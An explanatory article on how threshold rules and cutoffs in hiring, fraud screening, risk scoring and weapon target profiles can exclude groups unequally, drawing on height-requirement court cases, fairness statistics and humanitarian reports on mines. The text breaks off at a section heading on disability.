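# Threshold Features in Automated Targeting and Screening: Hidden Exclusions and How to Audit Them

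## What a threshold rule is and whom it can wrong

A threshold rule treats a case one way if a measured value is above a set point, called the cutoff, and another way if it is below. Automated systems make many decisions about people this way. A benefits office investigates claims with a high enough risk score, a website lets in visitors whose faces look old enough, a platform removes posts that software rates as probably abusive, and a weapon may apply force to objects within a certain range of sizes. Such a rule can fall much harder on one group than on another without mentioning either group. The problem is older than the software, and two court cases about height, one American and one European, contain most of what a newcomer needs to understand it.

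### Two rules about height

Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate who had studied correctional psychology, applied for a job as a prison guard in Alabama. State law required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches (157 cm) tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds (54 kg). Rawlinson weighed too little, so the state turned her down. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal employment law barred Alabama from applying these minimums to her and to the other women she represented.

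The evidence was a few national percentages for adults aged 18 to 79. The height minimum alone would exclude 33.29 percent of women and 1.28 percent of men, and the weight minimum alone 22.29 percent of women and 2.35 percent of men. The trial court calculated that together they would exclude 41.13 percent of women and less than 1 percent of men. The last figure cannot be right, since two rules together cannot exclude fewer men than one of them alone. The Court noted this in a footnote, put the true figure between 2.35 and 3.63 percent, and correctly thought the difference too small to matter. On any of these figures, women met the requirements at about six-tenths of the rate for men.

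Alabama objected that the percentages should have described actual applicants, not the whole population. The Court answered that a woman who knows she is too short or too light can see that applying would be futile, so she never appears in the application records. An audit that relies only on such records would miss her. The state also pointed to a clause that allowed exceptions for good cause, but it had not told applicants about the clause and had never asked for an exception.

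Rawlinson won her challenge to the rule that did not mention women, but in the same judgment the Court upheld a regulation that reserved for men the posts involving close contact with inmates in Alabama's male maximum-security prisons. That regulation explicitly excluded women, and the Court judged it under a separate provision on jobs for which sex is a genuine qualification.

Forty years later, in *Kalliri* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Greek rule that admitted candidates to police school only if they were at least 1.70 m tall without shoes. The rule applied equally to men and women, but until 2003 Greek law had required 1.70 m for men and 1.65 m for women. Maria-Eleni Kalliri was 1.68 m tall. She would have met the old minimum for women, but she fell short of the new one. The Court saw no adequate justification for the rule, but left the final assessment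 to the Greek court that had referred the case.

### Two gaps

Alabama said it needed strong guards, and Greece wanted police officers who were physically capable of the work. Both measured body size instead, which is easy to measure. A feature used in place of the quality that matters is called a proxy feature. It may also correlate with membership of a group, as height does with sex. When a rule that does not mention a group wrongly includes or excludes its members, the result is a hidden exclusion.

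Such a rule can have two gaps, which are easily confused. The first is between the proxy and the property it stands for, because some light people are strong and some heavy people are not. The second is between groups, because far more women than men fall below the cutoff. The percentages in Rawlinson's case concern only the gap between groups. Nobody had measured how many of the excluded women were strong enough to be guards. Alabama lost on this point because it was responsible for supplying the evidence and offered none. The Court added that if strength was what mattered, the state could adopt and validate a test that measured it directly.

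Either gap can exist without the other. Suppose a prison hired only applicants born after the fifteenth of the month. Birthdays don't predict strength, so the rule would be useless for selecting strong applicants, but it would reject men and women at about the same rate.

A running test in Philadelphia is closer to the opposite case. SEPTA, the region's transit authority, required applicants for its transit police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which asked the Supreme Court not to take up the resulting lawsuit, 10 of 83 women and 643 of 1,080 men passed in the three years for which the trial court had figures. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that a rule selects, and the impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's. The impact ratio for women against men was about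 0.6 under Alabama's minimums and about 0.2 in Philadelphia. The running test measured fitness more directly than Alabama's minimums did, but the gap between the sexes was much wider.

Direct measurement also doesn't settle where the cutoff should go. SEPTA's consultant, an exercise physiologist, asked twenty experienced officers about their most arduous tasks, and their estimate of the fitness required works out at 15 minutes and 40 seconds for the same distance. He rejected that estimate and recommended 12 minutes. SEPTA then held serving officers to nearly the same standard, and many failed. SEPTA could not identify any officer among them who had been unable to meet the physical demands of the job, and it had promoted and commended many of them.

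People can also dispute what a proxy is supposed to stand for. Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court majority that Alabama's size minimums for guards could not stand on the evidence offered, but he thought the state might have won by arguing that guards need to *look* strong. Size is a rather poor guide to strength, but it is a large part of looking strong. A defender of a threshold rule can therefore make the proxy fit better by redescribing the property it stands for. An auditor should get the rule's purpose in writing before anyone looks at the numbers.

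### Errors, and whom they hurt

Selection means being picked by the rule for the system's next action, such as a job offer, an investigation, the removal of a post or an attack. A rule can err by selecting someone who lacks the property it is meant to detect (a false positive) or by passing over someone who has it (a false negative).

| | The rule selects the person | The rule passes over the person |
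|---|---|---|
| The person has the property | Correct: a fraudulent claimant faces a check; a strong applicant gets the job | False negative: a fraudulent claimant escapes a check; a strong applicant loses the job |
| The person lacks the property | False positive: an honest claimant faces a check; a weak applicant gets the job | Correct: an honest claimant is left alone; a weak applicant does not get the job |

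The SEPTA officers who failed the run but did the work anyway are false negatives if the property in question is fitness for the work. If they had been applicants, the test would have kept them from being hired.

Which error hurts people depends on what they are selected for. A fraud check selects people for investigation, so it wrongs the honest claimants it selects. A programme that enrols patients for extra care wrongs the sick patients it leaves out. A group that mostly scores below the cutoff therefore benefits from the fraud check's rule and loses out under the care programme's, even if the scores and the cutoff are the same. This makes it risky to call a rule inclusive before asking what it includes people in. Hidden exclusion covers both errors, since honest claimants lose the freedom from suspicion that others have and sick patients lose treatment.

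An attack is the extreme case of harmful selection. To spare children, someone might add a minimum height to an autonomous weapon's target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that makes it apply force. A child taller than the cutoff would be a false positive, and so would every civilian adult above it, because height is at best a proxy for adulthood, and being an adult does not make anyone a lawful target.

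### Two meanings of "protected"

Lawyers use the word "protected" in two senses, and both can apply to threshold rules. In discrimination law, it describes characteristics that must not be grounds for disadvantaging someone. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the statute Rawlinson relied on, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and EU law also covers age, disability and sexual orientation. Everyone has a sex and a national origin, so men have this protection as well as women. Claims like Rawlinson's and Kalliri's depend on comparing how groups fare.

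Under the law of war, a protected person is someone whom no one may lawfully target. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and so are fighters who have surrendered or who are wounded and have stopped fighting. Protection depends on a person's situation and conduct, which can change in seconds without changing a height or weight reading, as when a soldier drops a rifle and raises both hands.

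This protection also does not depend on any comparison between groups. A weapon that selected civilian men and civilian women at the same rate would have an impact ratio of 1 but would still be attacking civilians. Equal error rates can answer a complaint of discrimination, at least in part, but not a complaint from someone who was immune from attack.

### When a gap between groups is unlawful

In both Europe and the United States, a rule that produces a gap between groups can be lawful if the gap has a good enough justification, though courts assess the justification differently in the two systems.

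EU law calls the wrong indirect discrimination. The test starts from an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is nevertheless lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are both appropriate and necessary. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the Greek height rule through these steps in turn:

- The rule treated men and women identically, so it was not direct discrimination. But many more women than men are shorter than 1.70 m, as the Greek court had already found, and that was enough to show disadvantage.
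- Keeping the police operational was a legitimate aim.
- The height minimum was a doubtful means to it. Some police work, such as traffic control, needs no great physical force, and where force is needed, shorter people do not necessarily lack the aptitude.
- It did not look necessary either, because Greece could test candidates' physical ability directly, at less cost to women.

The same reasoning applies to features other than height. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spanish pension case in which the dividing line was part-time work. More than 80 percent of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the EU court found indirect discrimination. The paper puts a Dutch rule for checking student grants in the same legal category. That rule scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to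 their parents' home.

The closest American concept is disparate impact. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that demanded a high-school diploma or a passing test score, when neither had much to do with performing the job and both shut out Black applicants disproportionately. Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. In the text published as the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (the EEOC is the federal agency that enforces the statute), it has three steps:

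1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice falls disproportionately on a group defined by one of the five characteristics that the statute lists.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer manages that, the person complaining can still win by pointing to an alternative practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

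None of the steps requires intent, and Rawlinson did not claim that Alabama had meant to keep women out. EU judges consider less harmful alternatives when deciding whether the rule was necessary, while in the United States the complainant has to produce one. Title VII also forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different sexes or races on employment tests, so an American employer with a scored test could not copy the older Greek arrangement of a lower cutoff for women. The statute covers only employment, so a person caught by a fraud check or a content filter has to rely on another law.

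The outcome depends heavily on how demanding the second step is. In 1999 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the SEPTA case, set a strict standard by requiring an employer to show that a discriminatory cutoff measures the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. The trial court had not applied that standard, so the appeals court sent the case back. In *Lanning v. S.E.Pennsylvania Transp. Auth* (2002), the Third Circuit accepted that SEPTA's running test met the standard, so the test was lawful even though women passed it at a fifth of the men's rate.

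The Justice Department now argues for a much lower standard. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) treats selection procedures as presumptively job-related and requires only that a practice be a rational way of serving a valid business purpose. This is the executive branch's reading and does not bind the courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor removes private and state-law claims. But the lower standard would probably change the result in a case like Rawlinson's. Alabama lost because it had no evidence connecting height and weight with the strength a guard needs, and under this standard a plausible connection might well have been enough.

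## How the position of a cutoff changes the gap between groups

Courts in both systems start from the size of the gap between groups, which depends partly on where the cutoff sits. Moving the cutoff can turn a gap that few people would notice into one that looks damning, without changing anyone's score.

### One pair of groups, four cutoffs

Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The lower group averages 0 and the higher group 0.25. This difference is small enough that a randomly chosen person from the higher group outscores a randomly chosen person from the lower group only 57 percent of the time.

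| Cutoff | Selected, lower group | Selected, higher group | Impact ratio for selection | Ratio for being passed over (higher group / lower group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 22.7% | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.30% | 0.45 | 0.998 |

The usual American test is the four-fifths rule. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) says that under this rule a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. In the example, the ratio is above 0.8 at the first cutoff and below it at the other three. The first cutoff is also the median of the two groups combined, which New York City's audit rules for hiring software use to measure gaps in scores.

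In the hiring study's data from pymetrics, a seller of hiring assessments, the cutoff was near the middle of the score distribution. It selected 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the two averages would be about 0.15 standard deviations apart. Raising the cutoff until only a tenth of white applicants cleared it would then lower the ratio to about 0.77.

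The ratio falls because a normal curve drops more steeply, relative to its height, further from its mean. At any high score, the lower group is a quarter of a standard deviation further along its own curve than the higher group, and this difference reduces its numbers by a larger proportion in the tail than near the middle. For every member of the lower group with a score of exactly *x*, there are e^(0.25*x* − 0.03125) members of the higher group, which is 1 at a score of 0.125, 1.24 at 1, 1.60 at 2 and 2.05 at 3. A rule that selects everyone above 3 therefore selects only from scores where the higher group is more than twice as common.

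Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive the general pattern. They divide the higher group's selection rate by the lower group's, which turns the impact ratio upside down, and call the result *D*. For a distant cutoff *t*, they approximate each tail by the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the cutoff's distance from the group's average. When they divide one tail by the other, the *t*² terms cancel, and *D* grows in proportion to

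e^(*t* · *ρ* · Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the groups' true averages and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is how faithfully the score tracks the true value. In the example, *ρ* is 1 and Δ is 0.25, so each further standard deviation should eventually multiply *D* by about 1.28. Between cutoffs 2 and 3 the factor is already 1.25.

Because *ρ* is in the exponent, a more accurate score widens the relative gap. If *ρ* were 0.5 for both groups, the impact ratio at cutoff 2 would be 0.75 instead of 0.57. The paper's title calls this effect a "trap", which is a somewhat loaded word. One of the paper's tests used a model that predicts five-year mortality from breast cancer, with records of 118,662 white and 16,820 Black patients in the United States. Selecting the top 5 percent by risk would include 8.8 percent of the Black patients and 4.5 percent of the white ones. If selection means earlier treatment,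 a good triage system should do this. The test varied accuracy only by adding artificial noise to existing scores, so it confirms the arithmetic more than it shows how better and worse models behave.

The pattern also depends on the shape of the curves. If both tails fell off exponentially, the ratio would settle at a constant. If the lower group's scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.2, any cutoff above 1.5 would select that group at a higher rate than the other. A cutoff of 2, for example, would select 4.8 percent of the lower group and 4.0 percent of the higher group. An auditor who knows only the two averages can't tell which group a high cutoff will select at a higher rate.

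The last column of the table moves the opposite way from the impact ratio. Schield, in *Statistical Literacy*, calls this Scanlan's paradox, after James Scanlan, a lawyer who has been writing about it since 1987. The rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative gap in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative gap in avoiding it. One of Schield's examples is the public schools of St. Paul, Minnesota, which narrowed the kinds of behavior that led to suspension, partly to reduce racial disparities. Suspension rates fell by more than a third for both Black and white students, but the ratio between them rose from 6.2 to 7.6. The schools changed which behaviors counted rather than moving a single cutoff, but the ratio can mislead in the same way.

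Anyone who runs a fraud check can therefore report whichever accurate figure looks better. At cutoff 2, one group is investigated at 0.57 times the rate of the other, while the ratio of their chances of not being investigated is 0.98. Scanlan favors a measure that converts each selection rate back into a distance on the normal curve and takes the difference, which is 0.25 at every cutoff in the table. This measure describes the scores well if they are normally distributed, but it doesn't show how many people the rule selects. The two selection rates themselves are harder to misuse than any single number derived from them.

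### Unequal measurement error

A gap can also appear between groups that are identical in the property the rule is meant to detect. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a decision maker whose estimates are right on average for every group but noisier for one. For example, recruiters may find applicants from foreign schools harder to judge than those from schools they know. The noise spreads out that group's scores, so more of them are very high or very low.

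Suppose true values in both groups average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One group is measured exactly, and the other with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.75. Variances add, so the noisy scores have a standard deviation of 1.25. A cutoff at 2 selects 2.3 percent of the exactly measured group and 5.5 percent of the noisily measured one. About 72 percent of the people selected from the noisy group are false positives, with true values below 2, while the exactly measured group has no false positives. The cutoff also misses about a third of the people in the noisy group whose true values are above 2.

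With a cutoff below the average, the effect reverses. At −1, the rule selects 84 percent of the exactly measured group and 79 percent of the noisy one. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, give the formula behind both results. For normal values, the selection rate at a fixed cutoff is

Φ((*μ* − *η*) / *s*),

where *μ* is the group's average, *η* the cutoff, *s* the spread of the measured scores, and Φ the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. Independent noise makes *s* larger, which shrinks the fraction toward zero and pushes the selection rate toward one half. A high cutoff therefore selects more people as measurement gets worse, and a low cutoff selects fewer.

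Some systems have a fixed number of places and move the cutoff to fill them, but this does not remove the imbalance between groups. Emelianov and colleagues show that the group with noisier scores gets more than its share of places whenever the system selects fewer than half of all candidates. In their model, requiring equal selection rates raises the average true quality of the people selected, because most high scorers in the noisier group are worse than their scores indicate.

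All of this assumes that the system uses noisy readings without correction. If the amount of noise is known, the system can correct for it by pulling each reading toward the average, in this example by multiplying it by 0.64. Only 0.6 percent of the noisy group then has an estimate above 2, against 2.3 percent of the other group, so the group with worse measurements goes from over-selected to under-selected. Raw sensor readings tend to behave like the uncorrected numbers, and well-fitted statistical predictions like the corrected ones. Predicting whom poor data will hurt therefore requires knowing which kind of number the cutoff applies to.

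### Calibrated scores and unequal error rates

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the property actually occurs. For example, about 80 percent of the cases scored 0.8 should have the property. It seems fair to require this of a score, and also to require that a rule make mistakes equally often in every group. The two requirements conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the property is more common in one group than in the other.

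In a small example, a red group and a blue group each have 100 people. Each person scores either 0.8 or 0.2, and the rule selects everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Red group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.8, selected | 50 people, 40 with the property | 25 people, 20 with the property |
| Scored 0.2, passed over | 50 people, 10 with the property | 75 people, 15 with the property |
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
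| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 5 of 65, or 8% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 15 of 35, or 43% |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, and everyone faces the same cutoff. But a red person without the property is about two and a half times as likely to be selected as a blue person without it. This happens because in each group a fifth of the people who score 0.8 lack the property, and many more red people than blue people score 0.8.

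Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score is calibrated in both groups, and the groups have the same average score among people with the property and the same average score among people without it, then either the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

That theorem concerns average scores, so error rates at a single cutoff can sometimes still match. Suppose different data let the system score 41 blue people at 0.68, 28 of whom have the property, and the other 59 at 0.12, 7 of whom have it. These scores are calibrated too, and at the same cutoff of 0.5 both blue error rates are 20 percent, matching the red ones. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Vijaykumar (2020) works out when such scores exist for a given cutoff and reports removing the error gap in one well-known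 dataset while keeping calibration. The method looks for the most accurate score that meets both conditions, which may be less accurate than the best score without them.

That dataset comes from COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recount the dispute over it in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white ones, and argued that it was biased. ProPublica's figures were accurate, and so was the developers' reply that a "high risk" label was right about equally often for both races.

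The argument that the gap is unfair is clearest for someone who would not have reoffended. This person did nothing to raise their group's base rate, but is more likely to be detained because of it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think cutoffs should not be judged by their error rates. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the sensible cutoff is a 25 percent risk for everyone. In the Broward data, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offenses, so a common cutoff gives different error rates even if every risk estimate is accurate. Equal false positive rates would require cutoffs of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard fits only this order.)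 Under these cutoffs, a court would detain a white defendant with a 20 percent risk but release a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a group's false positive rate can fall without making anyone better off. If the police began arresting many more Black people for minor drug offenses, and courts released them as low-risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because its denominator would have grown. Discarding information can also lower the rate. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk estimates for Black defendants less precise, the false positive rates became equal only once those estimates were barely better than chance.

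*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) reaches a similar view on philosophical grounds. If the cutoff already minimizes the total harm from errors, moving it to equalize false positive rates must increase that harm, and the paper argues that fairness gives no reason to accept the increase. It accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly.

These arguments depend on the quality of the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that police don't arrest Black and white people equally often for the same conduct, so a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the risk of crime for one group. Calibration also doesn't rule out deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by zip code, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each zip code default equally often, the bank's scores are calibrated,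 but it can still reject nearly all creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

Critics of error rates are right that a group's higher false positive rate may come from a lower cutoff or a higher base rate, and that an auditor can't tell which from the rate alone. But the rate still measures how often the system harms people who lack the property, and a large gap between groups is a good reason to look for a better score or a milder consequence.

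### What a simple rule gives up

A single cutoff on a single feature ignores everything else about a person. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that when a rule is this simple, under certain conditions another rule would be both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group. Some people still defend simple cutoffs as fair because everyone faces the same plain standard.

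In their model, a system ranks applicants and admits them from the top until the places run out. Applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, and their true value depends on their features alone, so two people with the same features are equally good whatever their group. The theorem relies on two main definitions:

- A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and leaving the others open, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average true value. At least one cell must mix people of different true value. Short decision trees work this way, and so does a single cutoff, with one cell above it and one below.
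- Disadvantage means that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people rises with every step up in true value. The two normal curves in the first example have this property.

The model also rules out coincidental ties between averages. Under these assumptions, every simple rule has an alternative that is at least as efficient and at least as equitable for any number of places, and strictly better on both measures for some number. Efficiency is the average true value of the people admitted, and equity is the disadvantaged group's share of them.

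An example adapted from the paper illustrates the proof. Each group has 100 people, and an applicant has value only with both of two qualifications. In the advantaged group, 90 people have the first qualification and 72 have both. In the disadvantaged group, 10 have the first and 2 have both. A rule that checks only the first qualification puts 100 people in its top cell and treats them all alike, although only 74 have both qualifications. If the rule instead takes the 2 fully qualified disadvantaged people out of that cell and admits them first, the first places go to better-qualified people than before, and more of those places go to the disadvantaged group.

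Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that whenever a group-blind rule lumps together people of different true value, using group membership would make it more accurate. In the example, 80 percent of the advantaged people in the top cell are fully qualified, against 20 percent of the disadvantaged, so someone who sees only the first qualification can gain accuracy by asking which group an applicant belongs to. Ranking by group would then put the 2 fully qualified disadvantaged candidates behind all 90 advantaged candidates. If the rule had checked both qualifications, group membership would have added nothing.

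Replacing a cutoff with a full statistical model can lower the disadvantaged group's share of admissions. In the example, a model that uses both qualifications to fill 74 places admits 72 advantaged people and 2 disadvantaged people, so the disadvantaged share is under 3 percent. If the simple rule filled the same places at random from its top cell, that share would be about 10 percent. The better rule that the theorem guarantees is different from both of these. It may have to use group membership explicitly, as it did in the example, and the law may forbid that. For some simple rules, the only improvements use a lottery to treat identical applicants differently.

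The theorem's assumption about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average. In the paper's counterexample, the disadvantaged group averages 0.174 and the advantaged group 0.182, yet there is a simple rule that cannot be improved on both measures at once. The theorem also does not cover scores that add up weighted features, as a points table does, and whether it extends to them is an open question.

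### Cutoffs joined by "and"

Many rules require a case to clear several cutoffs. Suppose an employer requires applicants to pass both a strength test and a language test. 90 percent of men and 74 percent of women pass the strength test, and 90 percent of native speakers and 74 percent of non-native speakers pass the language test. If the results are independent and the four combinations of sex and language are equally common, women are selected at 0.82 times the rate for men, and non-native speakers at 0.82 times the rate for native speakers. Both ratios satisfy the four-fifths rule. But the employer selects 81 percent of men who are native speakers and only 55 percent of women who are non-native speakers, a ratio of 0.68.

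A rule can even exclude an entire subgroup. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a rule that selects only Black men and white women. The rule selects half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women or white men.

Two cutoffs on one feature can exclude almost everyone in some subgroups while selecting each sex and each region at about the same rate. For example, suppose a rule accepts heights from 1.62 m to 1.75 m. In an invented country with equal numbers in each subgroup, northern women are about 1.55 m tall, northern men and southern women about 1.68 m, and southern men about 1.80 m. If heights vary little within each subgroup, the rule selects about half of each sex and half of each region, but almost no northern women or southern men.

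Auditors can check combinations of attributes, but *d* yes-or-no attributes have 2^*d* combinations, so 18 attributes give 262,144. Kearns and colleagues show that the data needed grows only modestly and that the main difficulty is computing time. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a standard machine learning problem for which no fast method is likely to work in every case. Ordinary learning methods often do well in practice, though, and the team used them to train a classifier with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups defined by 18 attributes. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making classifiers fair often produce classifiers that pass the check on each attribute separately but still have substantial gaps for combinations.

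An auditor can't demand equality for every subgroup, because the people a rule gets wrong are themselves a subgroup with an error rate of 100 percent. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to subgroups with reasonably simple definitions based on protected attributes, and they multiply each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. This weighting keeps chance results in tiny subgroups from dominating the audit, but it can hide a real exclusion. If a rule selects half the population but never selects anyone from a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of it, the weighted gap is only 0.005. Small groups that matter, such as wheelchair users, need a separate check, which the auditor has to plan before seeing the results.

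## Cutoffs on size, weight and other physical measurements

The oldest automatic threshold rule in warfare is the spring in a land mine, which gives way and sets off the mine when something heavy enough presses on it. Some newer weapons use cameras, radar and software instead, but they still apply force when measurements fall within set limits. They share the mine's main defect, which is that weight, size and speed are poor evidence of whom a soldier may lawfully attack.

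### How a target profile works

Article 36, a British organization that takes its name from the treaty provision on weapons reviews, describes the process in *Target profiles* (2019). It has three steps:

1. A sensor collects data about its surroundings. In a pressure mine, the sensor is a plate that a passer-by may step on.
2. The system compares the data with a stored pattern, the target profile. A mine does this mechanically, with a spring that yields to any weight above, for example, 10 kg.
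3. If the data match the profile, the system applies force, and no human first checks what set off the sensor.

A person who lays a mine chooses where to put it, but not when it explodes or whom it harms. The same is true of people who use torpedoes that react to a ship's sound or anti-armor munitions that react to a vehicle's heat and shape.

A profile can use only what the sensor measures. An army that lays anti-personnel mines wants to hit enemy soldiers, but a pressure plate measures only pressure, so weight becomes a very poor proxy for being an enemy soldier. A typical two-year-old weighs about 12 kg, so a 10 kg cutoff selects nearly everyone who can walk. A 40 kg cutoff would spare most children under ten but hardly any adult civilians.

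According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), civilians made up 84 percent of the casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2023. That share partly reflects where armies lay mines and how long the mines stay active. But a fuze that measured weight more precisely would not have helped much, because no weight cutoff can reliably distinguish soldiers from farmers.

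### Heavier cutoffs and civilian vehicles

Anti-vehicle mines have higher cutoffs. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* lists activation pressures for mines in national stockpiles, including 150 to 250 kg for Argentina's FMK-3 and 300 kg for its FMK-5. Human Rights Watch also reports that experts at an ICRC seminar recommended that pressure fuzes either require at least 150 kg or respond only to pressure over a significant area.

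The 150 kg minimum is supposed to keep pedestrians from setting off the mine, but it may not. *Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2012), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), describes biomechanical research at Loughborough University that casts doubt on the figure. A running adult's foot can hit the ground with a force of more than twice the person's weight, so someone who weighs 75 kg can briefly exceed the cutoff. Other fuzes are far more sensitive. A United Nations working paper rates trip wires as a high risk to individuals because a pull of 1 to 4 kg can set them off. The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) describes continuing discussion among states about whether such mines fall under the ban on anti-personnel mines.

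At best, then, a 150 kg cutoff separates vehicles from pedestrians, but not military vehicles from civilian ones, since each wheel of a small 1.2-tonne car carries about 300 kg. In 2022 a TM-62 anti-vehicle mine killed a tractor driver in a field in Ukraine's Chernihiv region, according to Human Rights Watch. Raising the cutoff further would do little good. A loaded grain truck can press as hard on a small plate as a tank does, because the tank's tracks spread its weight. Armies also want these mines to stop trucks and lighter vehicles, which GICHD (2016) includes among the intended targets.

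Better sensors help more with some targets than with others. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature and shape of a particular military submarine, but a profile that matches ordinary utility trucks driven by soldiers will also match the trucks of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

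Even a sensor that detects hot engines without error can produce mostly false positives. Suppose a weapon fires once, at the first hot engine it detects, in a district with 10 military and 90 civilian vehicles. If each vehicle is equally likely to come within range first, the weapon has a 90 percent chance of hitting a civilian one. Article 36 concludes that commanders must know everything in the area that matches the profile, including things they don't want to hit. Commanders can't learn this from tests that use only armored vehicles.

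### A height minimum meant to spare children

A weapon with a camera or laser scanner could estimate height. In one invented example, its target profile excludes everyone shorter than 1.5 m to protect children.

The table is based on the median heights in the World Health Organization's growth reference for school-age children and on the assumption that heights at each age follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 7 to 8 cm.

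| Birthday | Boys, median height | Boys above 1.5 m | Girls, median height | Girls above 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 149 cm | 45% | 151 cm | 57% |
| 13th | 156 cm | 79% | 156 cm | 82% |
| 14th | 163 cm | 96% | 160 cm | 92% |
| 15th | 169 cm | 99% | 162 cm | 96% |

Averaged over the four birthdays, about four in five children are above the line, so the rule does not protect them. At 12 it exposes more girls than boys, because girls have their growth spurt earlier, but by 14 it exposes more boys. These figures come mainly from measurements of American children taken decades ago. Where children are shorter, the rule would spare more of them, but it would usually spare more adults too.

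Changing the height cutoff doesn't solve the problem. A cutoff that spared 95 percent of boys on their 15th birthday would have to be about 1.82 m, which would also exclude roughly four-fifths of adult American men.

Most adults shorter than 1.5 m are women. About one in twenty American women are below that height, as are roughly half of women in Guatemala, where women's average height is close to 1.5 m. Hardly any American men are that short. Nearly all adults with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, are also shorter than 1.5 m. Like the height minimums for Alabama's guards and Greece's police, the rule affects women and men very differently, but under this rule shorter people are safer.

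The sensor measures a person's height in whatever position they are in, which can differ greatly from their standing height. A man 1.75 m tall measures about 1.35 m sitting on a chair, 1.3 m on his knees and less than half a meter lying down. Position can also make a person measure taller. If the system takes the top of the outline as the height, a child of 1.25 m, typical for a seven- or eight-year-old, measures about 1.55 m with both arms raised. Random error with a standard deviation of 7 cm would also increase the share of boys who measure above 1.5 m on their tenth birthday from about 3 percent to about 10 percent.

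If the profile is supposed to find lawful targets, its false positives include all civilians, adults or children, who are taller than the height cutoff. Its false negatives are short fighters and fighters who sit, crouch or lie down. The weapon would not attack a soldier who kneels to shoot, but could attack the same soldier after he or she stands up to surrender.

Article 36 calls exclusions of this general kind profiles of "what is not to be targeted" and objects that they reverse a legal presumption. The law of war presumes that people are civilians unless there is evidence that they are not. With a height minimum, everyone who matches the rest of the profile is open to attack unless a reading puts them below the minimum. Commanders might also use the exclusion to justify using the weapon in places they would otherwise avoid, so the number of attacks could rise. Article 36 suggests that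 operators should ignore such exclusions when they estimate civilian harm.

The objection is weaker where few kinds of object can appear and all are easy to recognize. Article 36 gives the example of a ship's missile defense that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

### Disability and movement

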